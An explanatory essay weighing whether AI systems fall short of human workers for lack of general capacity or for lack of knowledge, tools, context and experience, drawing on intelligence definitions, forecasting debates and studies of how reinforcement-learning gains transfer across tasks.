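# Whether general intelligence or accumulated knowledge, tools and experience explains the gap between AI systems and humans

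## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some work better than almost anyone but fail at other work that any trained employee can do. Researchers and commentators disagree about why. Some blame a shortage of what many people call raw intelligence, the general capacity to do well across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Others think the systems have enough of this capacity but lack the knowledge, tools and local information that a working adult has gathered. A third view emphasizes learning, since people improve at a job by doing it and AI systems, on this view, mostly do not. The answer matters for forecasts because developers still have to supply whatever is missing before AI overtakes people.

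Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, uses a small firm's tax return as an example in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) He would want an AI agent, a model that acts on a computer over many steps, to find receipts on different websites, work out what was missing, email whoever still owed an invoice, fill in the form and send it to the US tax authority. The agent would have to do this as well as a competent general manager could in a week. In June 2025, Patel put even odds on AI managing that by 2028.

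Suppose an agent tries, and the return it files leaves out a third of the firm's deductible expenses.

Perhaps the agent was capable enough but badly equipped. It had no login for the supplier whose site holds half the receipts. Nobody had told it that the owner pays for software with a personal card. Congress had changed a deduction after the agent's training data ended. The manager would have got all this right because of what she has and knows, and an agent with the same passwords, rulebook and briefing would have too.

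Alternatively, the agent may have had every receipt it needed but still lost track of which ones it had matched, recorded a refund as income, and, when two records disagreed, picked one without investigating. Such an agent would make similar mistakes when planning a conference or sorting out an insurance claim, and giving it access to more accounts would not fix them.

The wrong return looks the same whether the cause is a lack of general intelligence or a lack of knowledge, tools and experience, so pointing at failures does little to settle the argument. Real failures are also likely to have a mix of causes. Separating those causes requires six terms.

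| Term | Meaning | In the tax job | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capacity | Whatever lets a system do well across many tasks, including unfamiliar ones | Seeing that two records conflict and working out why | The model's weights |
| Knowledge | Facts and procedures the system already holds | The rules on deductions | The same weights |
| Tools | Things outside the model or person that do part of the work | Browser, spreadsheet, email account | Programs that the harness connects to the model |
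| Context | Information particular to one job or organisation | The owner's habit of using a personal card | Text in the context window |
| Experience | Past attempts, with feedback, from which the performer has learned | Last year's return and the accountant's corrections | Practice in training; within a session, the transcript |
| Learning efficiency | Skill gained from a given amount of experience | How few returns the manager needs before she can do one alone | A property of the training process and, separately, of the model within a session |

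### The parts of an AI system

The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. Developers first set a language model's weights by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post of August 2025, puts the amount of text at tens of trillions of tokens, which are roughly words. The model gains most of its knowledge and much of its general capacity at this stage. Both are stored in the same weights, and nobody can simply inspect the weights to tell them apart.

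In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts practice tasks, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each success or failure. This is the closest thing the model has to work experience, but it is inefficient. By the same post's estimate, each attempt yields roughly one bit of learning, however long it took. Patel makes the related point that an agent doing office work on a computer may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job properly.

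After release, the model works from a context window, the running transcript of the user's messages, the model's answers and its intermediate reasoning. It can improve within that window without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Patel gives an example from writing essays with a model, passage by passage. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. By the end of the session, the model had lost everything it had learned from his rewrites.

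The last part is the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a harness that compresses a long session into a summary. Patel found that the agent would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

The parts differ in how they can change once customers have the system. The weights stay the same until the developer trains and ships a new version. The context window changes with every message and starts afresh with each new session. A developer or customer can change the harness at any time, for example by adding a search engine or a file of notes that the agent reads each morning. Such notes give the agent something like memory, but people disagree about how far they can substitute for continual learning, which is lasting improvement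 from experience after a system has gone into use.

### What different people mean by intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid intelligence, a flexible, innate ability to deal with new problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has acquired over time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of an adolescent, who may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have less crystallised intelligence because they have had less time to learn. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes the opposite pattern in language models, whose superhuman crystallised knowledge seems to mask weak fluid intelligence. The post also points out that language models hold far more facts than any person, even though GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion connections, on the best public estimate, and the brain has perhaps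 100 trillion. It raises the possibility that models learn in a shallower way, which stores facts compactly but transfers poorly to anything new. Developers have since replaced the models it discusses.

Cattell's fluid and crystallized intelligence correspond loosely to general capacity and knowledge. They don't cover tools or context, because both describe abilities within one person's mind.

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would also cover machines and animals. They compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

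Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, such as a board game, that sends the agent observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which is at most 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The formula halves V for every bit of K, then adds up the results for all environments that a computer could simulate. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

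The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and not everyone accepts it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the formula. No program can compute K exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the step from definition to usable test as far from straightforward. Most important for the tax agent, the formula has no term for how an agent acquired its skill. An agent that starts with the tax code in its weights scores at least as well as one that has to work out the rules, and probably better, because it makes fewer mistakes at the start.

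In October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, equated intelligence with efficient cross-domain optimisation, meaning how well a system steers events towards its goals, across many kinds of problem, relative to the resources it uses. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, uses the formula "optimization power divided by resources used". Natural selection does badly by this measure because it needed enormous numbers of animals to produce eyes and wings.

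Deciding what to count as a resource is difficult. A summary in a later rerun of Yudkowsky's original post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, allows dividing by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into the system, which for a language model would include all its training. A commenter on his follow-up, *Economic definition of intelligence*, objected that something is a resource only if using it means giving up something else, so what counts as a resource depends on the goal. An agent may look brilliant if the resource counted is the electricity it uses while preparing the return, but slow if it is the text the agent trained on.

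Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, settled on a particular denominator. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, and each task contributes, in outline:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors measure how much of the solution the system holds before it starts. Experience measures the relevant, new information it receives while practising. Chollet counts every round of practice a system needs to master a task, so a slow learner that needs a hundred rounds is counted as using more experience than a quick learner that needs ten rounds of the same practice. Generalisation difficulty measures how much the real situations differ from the practice ones, allowing for what the developers built in. A task with zero generalisation difficulty adds nothing to the score. If two agents reach the same standard on equally difficult tax returns, but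 one needed half as much in priors and experience combined, that agent scores twice as high. Chollet weights each task by its value and then averages over the tasks.

He chose this construction because developers can get a machine to almost any level of skill on a fixed task by giving it unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, and that skill reveals little about how the machine would handle a new task. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person only because nobody is born knowing chess.

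Under Chollet's definition, a trained network that is no longer learning has no intelligence itself. He calls it a "skill program", a product of the intelligent process that made it. His example is a network trained on a single game. A language model that picks up a writer's taste within a session fits less neatly. One could call it a skill program with some working memory, which Chollet allows for, or a small intelligent system in its own right. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, contains the fair reservation that although efficiency at acquiring skills is surely a manifestation of intelligence, the everyday notion is probably broader.

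### Whether learning speed is part of intelligence

"The reason humans are so useful is not mainly their raw intelligence," Patel wrote. He credits their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. His claim is true only if intelligence means something narrow, such as the ability to solve a hard problem on the spot. Under Chollet's definition, much of what Patel lists is intelligence. A reader who holds that definition could accept every observation in the essay and still conclude that AI systems fall short because they are not intelligent enough.

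Legg and Hutter had already traced this ambiguity to time scale. They ask whether a young child, who adapts quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, who avoids mistakes the child would make today. They argue that coping with a hard problem at once depends on experience, while coping with it eventually may only require trying a vast number of solutions. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as fast as the problem permits. This definition includes learning speed, though their formula also gives credit for knowledge the agent had from the start. Standard IQ tests, by contrast, measure what a person knows and can solve on the spot. Legg and Hutter call these tests static, and somebody with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may do poorly on them.

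Part of the dispute is therefore about terminology, and using separate names for general capacity and learning efficiency resolves it. The rest is factual, because a system that handles unfamiliar problems well today may or may not improve quickly over six months in a job. A weakness in either ability could explain the failure on the tax return.

### Which humans to compare AI with

An unaided person has only what is in her head. Few people could prepare a firm's taxes that way, and a language model without tools can probably recite more tax law than most people. Those who claim that AI already knows more than any human are usually comparing it with an unaided person.

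Patel's general manager has a browser, accounting software, last year's tax return and the phone number of someone who can explain its oddities. Nearly every employee whom an AI agent might replace has similar tools and help, so comparing them with a bare model exaggerates the gap, while comparing an agent that has web search with a student in a closed-book exam understates it. Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison of intelligence are stricter. Both sides must face the same range of tasks, meet the same standard of skill and start with similar prior knowledge, so that the comparison measures how much experience each needs. Workplace comparisons rarely meet these conditions, and they don't have to if the employer only wants to know whether the tax return will be right.

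Comparing an AI with a whole organisation is different from comparing it with an individual, because a firm can call on a bookkeeper, an outside accountant and a lawyer, as well as records that outlast all of them. Chollet grants that pooling people over time, or giving them external resources, widens the range of problems they can solve, though he considers the gain incremental. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the advantage to the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. A head of government commands a state because millions of citizens regard it as legitimate, and an AI would not gain that authority by being able to out-argue every official.

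AI systems can also work in groups. Patel's essay on fully automated firms, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, mentions the "collective advantages" of AIs in its subtitle, and his June 2025 essay imagines copies of one model learning every job in the economy and merging what they learn. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* questions whether merging would work, since the networks of a copy trained as an accountant and a copy trained as a therapist will have changed in different directions. Someone would also have to remove the confidential details of the accountant's clients before merging the copies.

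## The view that general capacity decides

People who think general capacity decides agree that knowledge and tools matter, but regard them mostly as things that a capable mind finds or makes for itself. A manager who lacks a supplier's password asks for it. If she suspects that a deduction has changed, she checks the current rules, and if nobody has kept a ledger, she starts one. People who hold this view expect a sufficiently capable AI agent to do the same. If an agent keeps failing for lack of knowledge or tools, they think its more basic problem is that it isn't capable enough to get them.

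The fullest argument for this view starts from human evolution. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used it to support the larger claim that an AI able to improve its own thinking could use each improvement to make more, and soon far surpass people.

### The argument from human evolution

A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a larger prefrontal cortex, but its overall anatomy is nearly the same. Yet only humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. He argues that if size alone had been enough, modern humans would have evolved from *Australopithecus* much sooner, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly.

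He then asks whether each improvement brought less than the one before. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows the same thinking for 19%. If further thinking had little value, individuals who saved the energy and grew smaller brains would have done best, and brains would have shrunk. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. For example, when lamps become more efficient, people may spend more on lighting because each unit of electricity produces more light.

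The timing of human evolution supports the same conclusion. By Yudkowsky's figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. He admits that three named fossils prove little, since nobody knows how much cognition improved in each interval, but brain size plotted against time also shows no slowdown.

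Population genetics limits how small the later improvements to brains could have been. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has roughly a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do it in a population of N. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller advantages spread more slowly and are more likely to vanish, so brains could not have changed as fast as they did if later improvements had given almost no advantage. But this limit applies to gains in reproductive success, which Yudkowsky concedes need not match gains in intelligence. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny gain in intelligence can lead to many more offspring.

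Chimpanzees lack libraries as well as human brains, so writing may explain why only humans have reached the Moon. Yudkowsky accepts that any part of human success due to writing cannot also be credited to better brains. But he replies that intelligence produced speech and writing in the first place, and that apes could make little use of them. He thinks that even if a device could copy skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. Experiments comparing apes with young children test how much is due to brains and how much to accumulated knowledge more directly than his thought experiment does.

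His answer treats capacity and accumulated knowledge as complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more useful. That weakens the inference from apes to AI. Our ancestors' capacity grew when they had almost no stored knowledge, and the knowledge came later, whereas a language model already has much of that knowledge in its weights. Even if apes needed more capacity, something else could be limiting the model.

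Yudkowsky also considers whether the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses once. If it is, raising capacity above the human level might not bring a second jump of the same size. He replies that people may be barely over the threshold. People share ideas through speech, which is slow and loses information, while AIs could copy complete skills to one another. As evidence that people pool their abilities badly, he cites Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against a World Team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but he had been reading the team's online discussions, which Yudkowsky says in an added note substantially weakens the evidence.

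Yudkowsky argues that how quickly a more capable mind could produce its own knowledge and tools depends on what it starts with. A superintelligence in the thirteenth century, with no physics or chemistry, might need a while to construct advanced tools. He expects much faster progress in a world that already has vast stores of data and laboratories that make proteins to order. He infers that thinking usually limits research more than instruments do, because most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, although instruments do limit progress in astronomy and high-energy physics. His argument favors general capacity, but its fastest scenarios still rely on existing knowledge and equipment.

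Yudkowsky compares human intelligence to icing on a cake of chimpanzee intelligence, because people and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture. He wrote that he would be astonished if engineers built an AI as able as *Homo erectus* and then needed as long again to reach *Homo sapiens*. If that happened, he would conclude that they had matched *Homo erectus* by a method that didn't generalise, as chess programs match people at chess. Language models may have been built by such a method. Their developers began with human writing instead of an animal's ability to cope with its surroundings, which could explain how an agent can state the rules on deductions and still lose track of the receipts.

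### Computing power instead of hand-built knowledge

A separate argument comes from machine learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective." Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan a project as if the amount were fixed, so they build in their own understanding of the problem. This helps in the short term, but over a slightly longer period much more computation becomes available, and a general method that can use it performs better.

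Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game. In 1997, a computer beat Kasparov using a simpler approach, massive search on special hardware. Sutton recalls that the researchers who had relied on human knowledge did not accept the result gracefully.

Sutton's lesson is about methods, and a general method can produce a system as narrow as Deep Blue. The lesson also does not imply that knowledge is unimportant. Sutton criticizes knowledge that researchers write into a system by hand, and this does not include what a language model learns in pretraining.

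Sutton's lesson supports the case for general capacity only when combined with the observation that larger models tend to improve on many tasks at once, including tasks nobody specifically trained them for. A small example comes from *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, in five simulated environments before either had any practice there. The larger version scored higher in all five, by between 5 and 19 points out of 100. A single general improvement would explain that pattern, but a larger model usually stores more facts too, so the comparison doesn't separate general capacity from knowledge.

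### Forecasting from effective compute

If capability rises across all tasks as training grows, a single measure, effective compute, can summarize much of AI progress. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. For example, if a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and its new algorithms need only a quarter as much to reach a given performance, effective compute has risen fortyfold.

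Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and Tom Davidson, another AI forecaster, built models on this idea. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue hosted by Habryka, Cotra discussed the models with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. In Habryka's summary, the models estimate how much compute an AI would need before it could transform the economy and when developers will have that much. In the models, better algorithms reduce the amount needed.

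Cotra defended the approach by imagining a forecaster who had not yet seen any evidence. The forecaster might think it equally likely that AI would become more interesting as compute grew or that it would remain uninteresting because researchers lacked some deep insight that compute could not supply. She argued that anyone who then looked at what had happened should move strongly towards the first view.

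Estimating the amount needed is harder. One approach multiplies three numbers:

training compute = compute to run the model for one second × number of training examples × seconds per example

The last term reflects the horizon-length hypothesis, that a task is harder for AI systems to learn the longer they must wait for feedback. Feedback on balancing a broom comes in under a second, but feedback on running a company may take months or years. Suppose a model trains on 100 trillion examples lasting a second each. If each example instead had to be a task lasting a million seconds, or about twelve days, training would cost a million times as much. Kokotajlo guessed that developers could keep the short examples and add 100 million or fewer of the long tasks. On these figures, that would at most double the cost.

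For his guess to be right, most of what a model needs for a twelve-day project would have to come from general capacity it gained by predicting the next moment, with training on long tasks adding only a little. Cotra had originally given most of her probability to training that required more compute, but by 2023 she too saw short-horizon language models plus "tinkering" as the default. She still thought that weak in-context learning would mean larger models and more tinkering.

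The two quantities do not represent missing tools and local information separately, and these appear mainly as delay. Cotra and Kokotajlo both said that useful products had arrived more slowly than they expected, because making a model work in practice involves so many details. Kokotajlo concluded that this delayed things by a few years without greatly changing the compute required. Erdil was less confident, giving a 50% chance that in thirty years Davidson's model would seem to have captured all or most of what mattered.

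Someone can believe that general capacity explains the gap without forecasting AI from compute. Yudkowsky called it "entirely pointless" to predict AI by graphing growth in computing power alone, because each new algorithm changes what a given computer can do and so leaves no fixed threshold to calculate. In his chess example, Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3.0, was far stronger than Kasparov on 2.8 billion. Cotra and Davidson's models can include that improvement as extra effective compute, but this assumes that better algorithms do roughly what more computation would have done. That may be false if a new algorithm provides an ability that no amount of computation would have given the old one.

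### Failures that remain when the agent has tools

An agent with a browser and a spreadsheet may still choose the wrong one, misuse it or fail to notice an absurd result. Those who emphasise general capacity expect such failures because they count choosing tools and checking results as part of that capacity.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes several errors made by a Qwen3.5 model with access to files, spreadsheets and other office software. In one task, the model had to compare two versions of an online shop, and it calculated the conversion rate by dividing clicks by store views. It had the fraction upside down, and kept it even though the rates came out above 100%. In another task, it opened a workbook, saw formulas where it expected figures, and treated the values as missing. It also sometimes repeated a malformed request,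 such as sending text to a program that required a number, until it had used up its context window.

A larger collection of tools would not have prevented any of this. However, after Mehta and colleagues trained the model further, it divided store views by clicks and reopened the workbook to read the stored values. The model still had the same number of weights. Either the training raised its general capacity, or practice taught it particular habits it had lacked.

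### Whether practice on chosen skills generalises

The same ambiguity affects much recent progress. Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, skills that developers choose partly because a computer can check the answers. If a model programs better because it has done many programming exercises, its progress looks more like the result of experience than of growing general capacity, and there is no reason to expect it to improve at doing taxes. Defenders of the general-capacity view reply that practice in one field may build abilities, such as planning and checking one's work, that are useful in others.

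Xi and colleagues tested this with more control than most. They trained each Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning in one environment and then tested it in all five: an online shop, a question-answering task with search results, a Minecraft-style crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. The scores are averages over eight attempts. For the larger model, they were:

| Training environment | Score there before training | Score there after training | Average change in the other four |
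|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Across the five rows, training added an average of about 41 points in the environment where the model practised and 3.4 points elsewhere. Some scores fell sharply. For example, training in the grid world cut the model's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3.

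Practice carried over very well within a single environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60 points. The models had apparently learned a lot about how each environment worked and much less about acting in unfamiliar ones. Before this training, the 7-billion-weight model scored on average 11.7 points higher per environment than the 3-billion-weight one. In this small comparison, greater size improved performance more broadly than practice did.

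These models are tiny by current standards, and each practised in only one place. Mehta and colleagues used a model with 122 billion weights and 363 training tasks in 27 categories, typically requiring 30 to 40 turns of tool use. They first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then applied reinforcement learning. Its score on 40 similar tasks not used in training rose from 10% to 27.5%. The training tasks included no software engineering, but its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 44.9% to 47.7%.

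The model also ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts at the programming problems, up from 37.5%, although the reward included no explicit term for testing. Checking work is a general habit that would also help with other tasks, such as preparing a tax return.

The evidence is still modest. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data and has a commercial interest in the result. They ran the full experiment once. They also did not separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning, so the model may have picked up its testing habit from Kimi K2.6. The training tasks included some command-line work, which makes SWE-Bench Pro the better test of transfer.

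What a model practises seems to affect how far its gains spread to other tasks. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), the average gain fell by more than half when new tasks changed the structure of the decisions or restricted how the agent could investigate. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports much wider transfer. Training on command-line data alone raised a model's score on command-line tasks by 14.2 points, and its scores on software, web search and other tools by 5.0 to 11.8 points. But that model predicted how a computer would respond to an agent's actions rather than deciding which actions to take.

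Reinforcement learning may also change which existing methods a model uses more than it creates new ability. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Most often, training raised a model's success rate on a single attempt but lowered the number of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics.

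One exception was a puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, where training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also compared 16 answers per question from before and after training, and found that 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy absent from the earlier ones. Some of those strategies may be new, but 16 answers are too few to show that the original model could never have produced them.

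If later training mostly changes which strategies a model tends to use, pretraining remains the main source of its general capacity, which is the assumption behind the compute-based models. Benchmark scores would then be a poor guide to the growth of that capacity, because practice on selected skills could raise scores sharply in one field with little change elsewhere.

Both sides regard transfer as an important test. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that agents will often have to learn inside real organisations, which limits how fast AI can advance. He agrees that strong generalisation from games to open-ended work would count against his view. Cotra points out that outsiders cannot easily measure such generalisation, because they don't know what developers have trained their models on. She also doubts that weak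 transfer would necessarily slow AI progress much. In Habryka's dialogue, she suggested that developers could train a system directly in machine-learning engineering and use it to speed up AI research, even if it carried skills into new fields less well than a person does.

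## The view that knowledge and tools decide

Weak transfer between fields matters less if competence is mostly knowledge of particular things. Learning to cook does not prepare anyone to repair boilers, and on this view nobody should expect practice in a grid world to make a model better at shopping. People who hold this view believe that AI systems fail mostly where they lack knowledge or tools, and that brains explain less of human success than is usually supposed. Some of them expect AI to change the world slowly, because a civilisation's knowledge takes a long time to build up and pass on. Others expect AI to take over most office work soon, because they think developers can supply the missing knowledge and tools within a few years.

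### Intelligence as a large stock of content

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky began an argument, later known as the AI-Foom debate, about whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, its many small, modular ones. Hanson thinks minds are mostly content. He compares them to New York, where anyone can point out badly placed roads and subways. Few people would move to a better-designed city built elsewhere, because most of New York's value is in what it already contains.

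Hanson drew partly on the experience of Douglas Lenat, who built Eurisko, a self-improving program of the 1980s. Lenat concluded that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. In his next project, Cyc, he set out to write common-sense knowledge into a database by hand until the system had enough to read and ask questions for itself.

Hanson can also explain why people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which looks like evidence for a single general capacity. He thinks of the brain as a collection of specialised modules, and most tasks need many of them. Suppose there are 100 modules whose quality varies independently, and each task depends equally on 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tasks will share about 25 modules, so people's scores on them will correlate at about 0.5 even without a general capacity. Making such a mind much better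 would mean improving many separate modules, and Hanson doubts that one project could do this faster than everyone else combined.

Yudkowsky thinks intelligence is more like a car than a city, a machine with inputs and outputs that a single team can redesign. He also argued that a brain with 90% of the human architecture might do far less than 90% of human work, just as dialling 90% of a phone number correctly does not reach the right person. Chimpanzees seem to be an example, though Hanson suspected that they might instead lack the right social instincts. Yudkowsky's best question was whether there are "master tricks" for acquiring content faster, like the scientific method. Hanson answered that, according to a large literature on innovation, most progress comes from small gains.

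Pretraining looks a lot like a master trick. During the debate, Hanson expected machines to be able to use Cyc's database well before they could use ordinary human writing. Instead, developers trained systems directly on ordinary writing, without entering the knowledge by hand. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better* thinks Hanson's model implied that deep learning couldn't work, because each skill would need its own engineering. That reading may be too harsh, but Hanson was wrong about how machines would acquire content. He seems to have been more accurate about how much they would need, since the systems that succeeded had first trained on a large share of everything people have written.

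### Knowledge that no individual has

Hanson also argued that a community sharing its improvements would outgrow anyone working alone, as a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a related argument in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He thinks humans owe their dominance as a species to learning from one another over many generations, and that individuals are rarely clever enough to survive in an unfamiliar place without know-how passed down to them.

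One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but people who ate the root that way for years could still be slowly poisoned. A cook who only boiled it would save hours of work and notice no harm, so she does better to copy her elders than to trust her own reasoning.

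Modern industry also depends on knowledge that no individual has. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a millimetre. Making them takes many small techniques spread among many employees, who may not notice everything they do. A language model can't learn these techniques from text if nobody has written them down.

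Chollet applied this line of thought to AI in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary of the essay, in which he argues that the brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that the environment currently limits our intelligence more than the brain does. If so, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more. Chollet also denies in the summary that general intelligence exists, which is hard to reconcile with the measure of it that he published in 2019.

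In March 2026, he gave a more moderate version of the argument. He described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit, and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He wrote that clever people are close to this limit, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but people can get most of these from external tools.

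Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet had objected to people who treat intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the environment almost supernaturally. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. He also wrote that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic from the perspective of 1517. This second comparison helps Chollet more, because the people of 1517 had essentially the same brains as their descendants, so better brains can't explain the difference.

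The game of Go is a stronger counterexample. MIRI's reply mentions how quickly programs had recently improved at it. One of them, AlphaZero, became superhuman within hours by playing against itself, without studying any human games, so it didn't need the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. However, a program can play millions of games of Go and find out immediately who won each one, and few jobs allow that much practice with such quick and clear feedback.

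Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor also compare people across time in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that modern humans differ from ancient ones mainly in knowledge and technology rather than biology, yet can change the planet's climate. They therefore focus more on power, the ability to alter one's environment, than on intelligence. They see AI as another technology that adds to human power and expect its effects to arrive gradually, because people and organisations need time to change how they work.

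Comparing ancient and modern people shows how much knowledge can add when brains stay the same. It shows little about what a better brain could do with the same knowledge, because history has no example of one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have good support for their claim that power can grow enormously without any increase in individual intelligence, but they need further arguments to show that an increase in intelligence would add little.

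### Capable models without the right equipment

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also attributed the gap to missing equipment but expected very fast progress. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that obstacles kept people from using much of language models' ability, and he called removing them "unhobbling". He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee who had arrived five minutes earlier. It hadn't read the company's documents or talked to colleagues, it couldn't use a computer as an employee would, and it could think about a problem for only the equivalent of a few minutes. A person would also do badly on a hard mathematics question if they had to answer with the first thing that came to mind. Aschenbrenner thought developers could fix all this within a few years and produce something like a remote worker.

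They have since supplied much of what he listed. Models now reason at length before answering, search the web, run code and use other software, and some harnesses save notes from one session to the next. An agent doing the firm's taxes can open the supplier's website if somebody gives it the password, but somebody still has to tell it about the owner's personal card.

The share of recent progress that came from removing obstacles is harder to estimate. In a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant guessed that GPT-5.1 was built on a pretrained model of about the same quality as GPT-4o's. But GPT-5.1 can solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-4o can, by reasoning for more than 30,000 tokens. If the guess is right, a large improvement came with little or no improvement in pretraining, as Aschenbrenner would expect. However, developers had to train the model to use the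 extra reasoning, so they did more than remove an obstacle.

The history of agents suggests the same thing. According to another participant, Eli, simple harnesses did not work at first, but began to work after developers improved both the harnesses and the models and trained the models inside the harnesses. TsviBT, who disagreed with Eli about much else, gave a reason to expect this. When people imagine giving a model a new tool, he wrote, they picture what the tool would do for a person. A person who gets a spreadsheet already knows what she wants to find out and can see when a result is absurd. The model that divided clicks by store views made that error even though it had a spreadsheet.

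Aschenbrenner's forecast differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's largely because they assume different things about how hard it is to supply what AI systems lack. A developer can add a browser to every copy of a model at once. Unwritten local knowledge is harder to supply, because someone has to collect it in each workplace. Cameras and sensors could record how employees work, and an AI could then suggest improvements, but each firm would have to install the equipment and try the suggestions. The case for rapid unhobbling is therefore strongest for work that depends on general tools and written instructions.

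### Knowledge in place of fluid intelligence

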